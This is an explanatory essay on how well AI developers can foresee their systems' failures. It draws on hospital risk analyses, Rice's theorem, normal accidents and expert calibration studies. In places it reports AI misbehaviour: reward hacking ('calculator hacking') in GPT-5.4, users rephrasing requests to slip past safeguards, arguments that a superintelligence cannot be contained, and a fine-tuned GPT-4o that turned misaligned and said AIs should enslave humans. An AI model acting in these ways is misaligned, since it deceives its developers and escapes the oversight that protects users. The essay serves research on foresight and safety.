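# Whether the designers of complex AI systems can anticipate how they will fail

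## What it means to anticipate a failure

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff usually try to work out how it could go wrong. They test it, pay people to attack it, and write up the risks they know about. Once the public starts using the system, some of the failures they expected happen, some don't, and others happen that nobody had listed. Comparing the predictions with what happened is one way to measure how well the designers of a complex system can foresee its failures. Other fields have been trying to predict failures for longer. Aerospace and car engineers draw up formal lists of possible failures. Hospitals took up the practice in the early 1990s, and researchers have checked a few of their lists against incident records.

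A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can go wrong. A chatbot that invents court cases on two different days has failed twice in the same mode. To *anticipate* a failure means to state beforehand what kind of failure it will be, how often it will occur, or what will trigger it. Two people who disagree about whether a failure was predictable may be thinking of different items on that list.

### Trained models and written programs

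An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. If the app charged the tip twice, someone could find the lines responsible, and a patient enough reader could have found them before launch. Large programs often surprise the people who write them, but the cause is still in code that a person wrote and other people can read.

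The makers of a language model write code too, but most of the important code describes a training process. They choose an architecture (the layout of the network), a body of data and an objective, which for a language model is at first mostly to predict the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's connections when the model makes mistakes. The result is a file of billions of these strengths, called weights, with no line instructing the model to invent a court case if it can't find a real one. Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and sets up the trellis but can't say where each branch will go.

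An engineer with a full specification can list possible failures by going through it clause by clause and asking how the product might depart from it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody engineers AI systems line by line to such a specification. Anyone listing an AI system's possible failures therefore has to rely on other sources, such as experience with earlier models, tests, or imagination. The list can also become outdated because AI developers keep retraining their systems and connecting them to new tools, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification.

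*AI and World Models* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that the only way to predict what a neural network will do with a given input is to run it on that input, and that passing a test shows only that the network can pass that test. This seems right about guarantees but goes too far about prediction in general. A pollster can't deduce how anyone will vote but can still get useful numbers from a sample. Similarly, a developer can run a model on a sample of realistic requests and estimate how often it will misbehave on similar ones, though the estimate may not hold for requests unlike any in the sample.

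### Kind, frequency and trigger

Suppose a railway company builds a chatbot that answers passengers' questions about tickets. Before launch, the team might predict that the chatbot will sometimes quote a refund rule that does not exist, which is a forecast of the kind of failure. It might also predict that this will happen in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, which is a forecast of frequency, or that it will happen when a passenger asks about two tickets in one message, which is a forecast of the trigger. The team can use the first forecast to decide what to watch for, the second to help decide whether to launch, and the third to decide where to put the fix.

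Predicting one of these correctly doesn't imply predicting the others, because they draw on different knowledge. Someone who has seen an earlier chatbot invent refund rules can predict the kind of failure without knowing anything about the new one. The frequency depends on the passengers as much as on the model. If few of them ask about two tickets, the failure will be rare even if that question reliably triggers it. A tester who finds a message that makes the chatbot fail every time knows the trigger but not how many people will type it. A team that samples a few hundred thousand conversations can estimate the frequency fairly well without knowing the cause.

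In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 known ways. They used deployment simulation, which means giving a model past conversations and recording how it would have replied. One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that scores well in training without being what the developers wanted). It was on the list because it had already appeared with GPT-5.1. They forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

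Hospital staff have also had trouble estimating how often failures occur. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams in English hospitals that applied failure mode and effects analysis to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In this standard procedure, a group maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores every item. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database, 13 (59 per cent) were of types that the teams had listed. But the teams' probability scores bore little relation to how often each type appeared in the database. The teams expected one particular failure to occur every three or four days, while its recurrence was rated "rare" in the database. Staff don't report every incident, so incomplete reporting may explain part of this mismatch.

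### Four ways foresight goes wrong

The simplest way to miss a failure is never to think of it, as happened with the nine incidents that the hospital teams had not listed. Such a failure need not be hard to imagine. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, where the patient didn't get the drug, and this was the most common type of incident in the database.

People can also think of a failure but dismiss it as too unlikely to prepare for. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes this from a failure nobody imagined, but counts both as surprises. The team takes no precautions in either case, so an outsider can tell them apart only from a record of what the team considered.

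Sometimes the warning arrives and somebody overrules it. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a team at a British cancer centre that listed 36 ways in which lung radiotherapy could fail. One entry reads "Dose check fail overridden": an independent calculation of the radiation dose disagrees with the treatment plan, and a member of staff carries on regardless. The team gave this 9 out of 10 for severity and the worst possible score for detectability, because no later step would catch it. (The entry describes something that could happen. It is not an incident report.)

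Finally, people may foresee a failure, take it seriously and build a safeguard that fails. For example, AI developers expect some users to ask for dangerous help, so they build in protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps.

The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. A longer list, or a more varied group of people writing it, might have caught the omitted doses. Neither would help with an overridden dose check, where the calculation has already revealed the problem and the organisation must settle who has the authority to stop the treatment. Someone who counts every bad outcome as a failure of foresight will underestimate designers' foresight, and may recommend more brainstorming to an organisation that needs a better safeguard.

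### Insiders and outsiders

An *insider* is a person in the organisation that built the system, with access to its code, training data, internal tests or usage records. An *outsider* did not build it and has only public access or whatever access an agreement grants. Insiders and outsiders differ in knowledge, access and incentive, and a person with an advantage in one may lack it in another, so insiders may not foresee more failures than outsiders.

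Knowledge depends the least on position. One of Aven's types of surprise is the "unknown known", where the people assessing a risk lack knowledge that others have. A ticket clerk may know which refund rules confuse passengers, and the engineers who build the chatbot may not. The hospital study gives a small example. After the teams had finished, Shebl and colleagues sent the lists to 56 healthcare professionals who had declined or failed to take part. Only three replied, and one of them named important failures that the lists left out, such as those in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight. One reply out of 56 proves very little about outsiders, and these people were outsiders only to the team, not to the hospital. But it does show that colleagues in the same hospital can know about failures that a team has missed.

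Outsiders have different degrees of access to a model. Some can only send it inputs and read its outputs (black-box access), while others can inspect its internal numbers (white-box access). Access to usage records also varies. Williams and colleagues worked from private ChatGPT conversations, whereas an outside researcher would have to rely on public collections of chats. An auditor under contract may still see more than most of the developer's employees do.

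The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. Outsiders have incentives too. A security researcher gains a reputation from a dramatic finding, and a paid auditor wants repeat business. So when an outsider publishes a failure that the developer never mentioned, the outsider may have known something the developer didn't or had a better reason to look, or the developer may have found it first and kept quiet.

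### Scoring a forecast

Before launch, the railway chatbot's team lists 12 failure modes. Over the following year, 8 of them occur, along with 5 that were not on the list. The team therefore anticipated 8 of the 13 failure modes that occurred, or 62 per cent, and 4 of its 12 warnings did not come true. Both figures are necessary, because a team can raise the first by listing everything it can think of, but more of its warnings will then prove wrong.

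Both figures are less reliable than they look. The 4 warnings that did not come true may include the team's most useful ones, if they led it to fix problems before launch. Others may have come true without anyone noticing. The 62 per cent also depends on how finely the scorer divides failures. If the 5 unlisted failures all involve wrong prices and the scorer counts them as one mode, the team has caught 8 of 9, or 89 per cent, even though the chatbot is the same. Real lists vary greatly in how finely they divide failures. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite lists for radiosurgery, a precise form of radiotherapy, that range from 86 failure modes to 409. Their own list has a single entry for a treatment plan that the machine can't deliver, though many different errors could produce one.

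The result also depends on whether one counts failure modes or incidents. The hospital figure of 59 per cent is a share of incidents, so omitting one frequent failure mode lowers it considerably. At the cancer centre, 13 of 38 reported incidents (34 per cent) fell outside the list, and most of these were delays and problems with appointment times. Both counts give a late appointment the same weight as a wrong dose, so severity needs separate assessment.

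For frequencies the usual measure in what follows is *factor error*: the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1. Williams and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "symmetric multiplicative error". Suppose the railway team made these forecasts for three of its listed failures, per 100,000 conversations:

| Failure mode | Forecast | Outcome | Factor error |
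|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a refund rule that does not exist | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Gives an out-of-date timetable | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A ratio measures forecast error for rare failures better than a difference does. The forecast for revealed bookings was off by 9 cases and the one for timetables by 40, but expecting one breach of privacy and getting ten is the worse mistake. The ratio doesn't show, however, that the team's forecast was too low for bookings and too high for timetables. It is also undefined when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add a half to every count and one to every total before taking the ratio.

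*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities or rates and what then happens. If the team had given each of its 12 failure modes a 70 per cent chance of occurring, it should have expected 8.4 of them, and 8 occurred, so it was well calibrated. If it had said 95 per cent for each, it should have expected 11.4, and it was overconfident. A team that forecasts rates is poorly calibrated if its forecasts are consistently lower than the outcomes. A well-calibrated team may still not know much, since giving every failure mode a 70 per cent chance doesn't show which 8 to prepare for. Calibration on the list also doesn't cover the 5 failures that were not on it, because the team never gave them a probability. It can forecast those only as a group, by saying how likely it is that something unlisted will happen. Williams and colleagues did roughly this when they recorded in advance the hypothesis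 that no new misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic above a rate of about 0.003 per cent.

### Hindsight, and why forecasts need writing down

All of this assumes that someone knows what the team expected. Asking the team afterwards is unreliable because of *hindsight bias*, which Roese and Vohs (2012) describe as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event.

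*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence stating the outcome, and for most of them the stated outcome was false. In all 24 comparisons, people gave a higher probability to an outcome after reading that it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the gap was still 9.2 points. Reading the outcome also changed which facts in the passage seemed important. The same effect may mislead anyone who reads old logs after an accident and wonders how the engineers missed the signs.

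The strength of the effect is less settled than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication register entry, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the failures, a Brazilian study with 431 participants that found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. The two failed replications both looked at depressive symptoms and their main results are worded almost identically, so they may not be independent. However, the review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) says that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

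Another study that Fischhoff describes is reason enough to put forecasts in writing. People estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the things they believed had happened. A developer who says "we always knew that was a risk" after an incident may be sincerely misremembering in the same way.

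A forecast counts only if somebody writes it down before the outcome is known and specifies how they will recognise and count each failure. Otherwise a vague entry such as "may give inaccurate answers" can be read to cover whatever happens. Williams and colleagues fixed their measuring procedure and froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts used in their main analysis before they looked at the held-out data from real use. However, those forecasts incorporated a change to the method made after the model's release, so they were made without knowledge of the outcome but not strictly before it. The hospital lists fall further short of this standard. The antibiotic teams met in 2009, and the incidents in the database run from January 2006 to January 2009. The 59 per cent therefore measures how well the lists covered things that had already happened in the hospitals where the team members worked.

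## Theoretical arguments about what designers can foresee

People argued about how well designers can foresee a machine's behaviour long before anyone could check developers' forecasts against real use. The arguments cover machines that learn, computer programs in general, complicated industrial plants, and experts judging their own work. A good argument can rule out some kinds of foresight, or give a reason to expect more of it from one group than from another, but it can't establish how accurate developers' forecasts are.

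### Lovelace, Turing and Wiener

In 1843 Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark suggests an argument that designers should never be surprised:

1. A computer only carries out its instructions.
2. Its designers wrote the instructions, so they know them.
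3. Therefore its designers know what it will do.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, rejected the inference that someone who knows a machine's rules can foresee everything it will do. He thought it rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. Someone can learn the rules of chess without knowing how any particular game will go. He added that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly.

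Turing also described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The challenge was for people who could see only the inputs and replies, since Turing had the program and could have worked out any answer by hand. The program is also close to a worst case for predicting a system's behavior from samples. A chatbot that answers a refund question correctly will usually answer a reworded version correctly too, so an outsider can learn much more by sampling its replies than Turing's challengers could.

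If the machine learns, its designers don't even know all its instructions. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Fixed rules would govern the learning, while the rules the machine learned would keep changing. In a language model, the training code corresponds to the fixed rules and the weights to the changing ones. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, especially late in the education of a machine whose basic design had already been shown to work. Parents and schoolteachers are in much the same position. Developers have since made some successful forecasts without knowing anything about a model's internals.

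Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried that understanding would come too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may always be able to understand their machines eventually. But a machine can finish a task before anyone understands how it is doing it, and by then a warning is useless. His example was IBM's checkers (draughts) program, which used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that could be "quite unforeseen".

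Wiener's own account of the program suggests that its designers could have foreseen more than this. He noted that such programs played the end game clumsily because they kept using the same strategy after it stopped being suitable, when few pieces were left. Someone who knew that about the design could have predicted the kind of failure and what would trigger it, without predicting individual moves. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. Similarly, the owner could have foreseen that problem by thinking about the goal, without knowing how the machinery would pursue it.

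Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* later that year. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but this doesn't help much with predicting it, because the programmer still has to work out what follows from the rules. Turing said people take that step for granted.

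### Rice's theorem

Some writers have looked for a mathematical proof that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. In the theorem, a program's behaviour means the output it gives for each input, or the fact that it runs forever and gives none. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

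The proof depends on an earlier result about the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this. Suppose someone had such a procedure, H. They could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

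Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to show that no algorithm can solve what they call the harming problem, which is to determine whether running a program will harm people. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a checker can answer correctly for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. We want to know whether T stops on I.
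3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise doesn't.
5. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any non-trivial property P of a program's behaviour. We can assume that a program which runs forever on every input lacks P, since otherwise we can use the property of lacking P instead. Let G be a program that has P. We can then write a program that runs T on I and, if T stops, behaves exactly like G. This program has P if T stops and lacks it otherwise, so a checker for P would again solve the halting problem.

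Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that containing a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) is impossible, because its keepers would need to predict whether its actions will cause harm. But the proof only rules out a checker that works for every program. Although *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also considers powerful AI uncontainable, it notes that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a direct reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that people routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, even though no procedure could do so for all code.

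The question of whether the railway chatbot, as it stands today, will ever quote a refund rule that doesn't exist is decidable in Rice's sense. The answer is either yes or no, so either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. The team may still be unable to find out which answer is right, but Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether they can.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now shows that people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. A *busy beaver* is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among very simple machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the paper reported that the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had yet proved what some 40 rival machines would do. In 2024 an online collaboration called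 the Busy Beaver Challenge finished the proof that this machine is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, and settling the five-state case took decades even though these machines are tiny.

Alfonseca and colleagues accepted that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. They argued that this wouldn't help with a superintelligence, which would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. CSER replied that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

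Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check every possible AI but argue that developers should build systems that are guaranteed to stop. Many neural networks already meet this condition. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and judge every output.

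They admit that this would be hopeless in practice. A 20-character message, at 8 bits per character, has 160 bits and so about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> possible values. Testing a billion billion of them every second would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> years. The developers would also need a way to judge each output, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty with their proposals. If the network runs in a loop, as it does in AI agents, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless the number of steps is limited.

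Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system is not enough if the system can modify itself. The preprint extends Rice's argument to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. This is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent guarantee. It matters less for a forecast about one release, although the developer will have to renew the forecast each time the model changes.

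Researchers also disagree about which properties Rice's theorem covers. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that it applies only to what a program computes, not to how it computes it. For example, anyone can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps, as the Alignment Forum explainer *Rice's Theorem* notes. Alfonseca and colleagues had claimed that deciding whether a machine is intelligent is also impossible. Fox replies that Rice's theorem doesn't apply here because intelligence probably depends partly on speed, since a ChatGPT that took a year to answer would seem less intelligent. This exception seems less helpful for safety, which depends mostly on what the system does.

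For developers, the more important limitation is that Rice's theorem applies only to algorithms that must always answer correctly. An algorithm can still exist that sometimes answers "don't know", or that rejects some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones. Statistical forecasts are also possible. If a team expects 20 invented refund rules in every 100,000 conversations, Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that number will be wrong.

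### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems were bound to surprise their designers because of how their parts fit together. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are *interactively complex*: their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. Some are also *tightly coupled*: one event quickly leads to another, with little slack or time to intervene. Small faults are always occurring in any large system. If the system is both complex and tightly coupled, some of these faults will eventually combine in an unexpected way and do serious damage before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because he thought they were common.

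At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went off, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it had closed and that there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer could easily have listed a stuck valve or a misleading light as a possible failure. The accident happened because both occurred at once and the operators drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion.

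Combinations of failures are hard to list because there are so many of them. If each component in a 50-component system can fail in only one way, there are 50 possible single failures, 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. A team that spent ten minutes on each would finish the single failures in about a day, but would need about five 40-hour weeks for the pairs and more than a year and a half for the triples. Failure mode and effects analysis, the method the hospital teams used, usually considers failures one at a time.

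The number of possible combinations of components overstates how hard they are to test, because most components don't interact and a single test can cover many combinations. For example, nine well-chosen tests can try every pair among 50 on/off switches in all four combinations of settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them, and that none needed more than six.

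It's less clear how much this helps chatbot developers. A passenger's message isn't a setting of 50 switches, so testers would first have to decide which features of a conversation to vary. The model's billions of weights also don't divide neatly into components that can work or fail.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin gave a different reply to Perrow. They studied organisations that ran complex and dangerous systems with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These *high-reliability organisations* trained constantly, kept backup staff and equipment, and encouraged people to report mistakes. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop flight operations if they saw something wrong.

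This is a good reply to Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but it mostly doesn't address his claim about foresight. The sailor only needs to notice the loose cable in time, not to have predicted it. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors a model closely and can withdraw it quickly might do well even if it predicted the model's failures poorly.

A good safety record can also be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan reviewed the history of American nuclear weapons operations, which had never led to an accidental nuclear war, and found a series of close calls. But a weakness of Perrow's theory is that he judged complexity and coupling without a scale for measuring them, so after an accident it is tempting to decide that the system must have been complex and tightly coupled all along.

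### Underspecification

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought there was "probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions". He used this to argue for searching at random. But it also makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict, because solutions that satisfy the teacher equally well may behave differently after training.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the developer's test. If those models behave differently in use, the developer can't tell from the test which kind of model the process has produced.

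They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the number of people whom each infected person infects per day and D is how many days an infection lasts. An early growth rate of 0.1 per day could come from β = 0.3 and D = 5 or from β = 0.15 and D = 20. In the standard equations, about 6 per cent of the population are infected at the peak in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. A model could therefore fit the early data perfectly and still be badly wrong about the peak.

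The paper also reports experiments with real machine-learning systems. In one, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. On the usual ImageNet test, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. When they brightened the images instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The normal test therefore did not show how much the classifiers would differ on pixelated images.

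Those were small image classifiers from 2020, and later work gives a more mixed picture. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image classifiers and found that accuracy on the original test often predicted accuracy on new kinds of images very well, with some clear exceptions. For language models, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 additional small models with different seeds. Most developed in much the same way, but a few were outliers. Frontier models cost far too much for anyone to train 50 copies to compare them, so it's hard to know how large the effect is in them.

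D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly for the behaviour that matters in their intended use. Deployment simulation is appealing partly because it does this.

### Who should see best

Even if some failures are foreseeable, the people who built a system may not be the best at foreseeing them, although they have the code, the training data and the test results. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observed in *Machine behaviour* that the computer scientists and engineers who created AI systems were also the people who most often studied their behaviour. They know how to build such systems, but few have much training in experimental design, sampling or observing behaviour in natural settings. Similarly, a physiologist may know exactly how a bird's muscles work and still need a field biologist to explain how the flock behaves.

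The argument is about engineers' training, and a company could deal with the problem by hiring behavioural scientists, who would then have an insider's access as well. It also describes the field in 2019, before hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. But it suggests that a developer could give its engineers full access and still miss failures that someone from another field would think to look for.

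The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had found a reason to trust the builders more. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he described a *certainty trough*. The people who produce a technology know about its compromises and awkward test results, so they are fairly uncertain about it. People who are committed to it but don't build it, such as managers and users, see only the finished product and are much more confident. Opponents of the technology and supporters of its rivals are the most uncertain. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the builders, the committed users are at the bottom of the trough.

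If this holds for the railway chatbot, the engineers who tested it have more doubts than the manager who approved it. The manager's forecast might then be overconfident even though it came from an insider. But the engineers can still worry about the wrong failures, and MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on historical research that doesn't measure whose predictions came true.

For *Seductive Simulations?*, Lahsen (2005) interviewed and observed climate modellers and atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found that modellers could become so attached to their models that they were less able than some users to recognise the models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate builders from users, because a modeller who builds one part of a climate model has to rely on colleagues for the rest.

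AI companies have a similar division of labour. One team may train a model, another test it and a third turn it into a product, so each team is a user of the others' work. A certainty trough could form inside a single company, with the product team trusting a safety score that the testers have doubts about. Lahsen's study is qualitative, so it can't show how often builders miss what users notice, but it gives a plausible reason why more access might not always lead to better judgement.

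### What evidence could test

Rice's theorem rules out only a perfect checker for all programs, so it can't be used to predict how accurate developers' forecasts will be. Turing's account of the teacher suggests that if developers predict a model's behavior mainly from experience with similar models, their forecasts should be most accurate for small updates to a familiar design and less accurate when the design or training method changes a lot. Inspecting a model's internals should then help most with unfamiliar models.

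Investigations of individual failures can test Perrow's theory. If it applies to AI, investigators should often find several minor faults that people had anticipated separately but not in combination. If most serious failures instead have a single cause that someone had already identified, the theory explains little about them, and the companies probably failed to act on warnings. The high-reliability school would expect companies with similar models to have different safety records, depending on how they are organised.

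D'Amour and colleagues' work implies that two models with the same score on a developer's tests may fail at different rates after release. The difference should be smaller when the tests resemble real use.

Researchers could compare builders with other people by asking both groups to predict the same system's failures and give probabilities. MacKenzie's certainty trough implies that the builders will be less confident than committed users. If Lahsen is right, some users will still find faults that the builders have missed. Both could be true, since a builder can have doubts and still overlook something. To test whether different expertise helps, as Rahwan and colleagues' argument implies, the researchers would also have to give everyone the same access; otherwise, an engineer might do better only because she had seen the logs.

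## Experiments in which experts predict results

Since the 1970s, researchers have run small experiments to test experts' predictions, mostly without the systems' builders. Specialists commit to an answer, and the researchers compare it with a measured outcome or with the answers of people who had fuller information. A score means little without a baseline, since an expert who picks correctly between two options half the time does no better than chance.

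### Causes missing from a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of failures. A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full tree for a car that would not start had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch. Some used the full tree and others used a version without three of the named branches.

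Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of the delays under "other" and 39 per cent under the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "other", but the share only doubled, and they blamed most of the missing delays on the causes they could still see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

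The experiment compared people's answers only with other people's estimates, not with garage records, so it shows that people were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems but failed to use that knowledge when the diagram left them out.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later compared experts with laymen. It found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened fault tree, although they still didn't fully adjust for it.

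Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the effect: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trust would be a particular problem for an outsider asked to review a developer's list of risks. She might do better to write her own list before reading the developer's.

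### How sure the experts are

Unlike the fault-tree study, a 1976 engineering study described by Slovic and colleagues compared predictions with a physical outcome. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment would have to be before the clay underneath gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. About half of the ranges should have contained it, but none did.

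If the seven engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen only once in 128 times. But they were all predicting the same embankment, so one odd property of the clay could have misled them all. The study is therefore strong evidence that these engineers were overconfident about this clay, but weaker evidence that engineers in general are overconfident. Its result is consistent with other experiments, in which people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value, and between 20 and 50 per cent of the true values fell outside instead of 2 per cent.

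Experience doesn't necessarily make experts better at predicting failures. Strigini (1996) argues in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* that people become good at a kind of judgement by seeing many similar cases and learning how each turned out. An engineer who designs a circuit can test it to find out whether she was right, but one who judges that software will fail less than once in a billion hours will probably never find out, and neither will the colleagues who taught her.

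Strigini expected experts to be fairly reliable at spotting types of flaws they had seen before. He also thought it more reasonable to trust an expert who says a product won't be reliable enough than one who says it will, since the first has probably seen projects fail in that way. By this argument, a chatbot developer should get better at predicting common failures, which turn up within days of a release, but may learn very little about rare ones.

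### A result that researchers did not expect

*Emergent Misalignment*, published by Betley, Tan and colleagues in early 2025, described a failure that seems to have surprised almost everyone who worked on language models. The team *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant never mentioned.

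The model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. But in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, it also began asserting that AIs should enslave humans and giving harmful or illegal advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The team called this *emergent misalignment*.

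Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment. A model trained on the insecure answers also showed none when the team had rewritten the requests to give a legitimate reason for insecure code, such as a class on computer security. So the insecure code was necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

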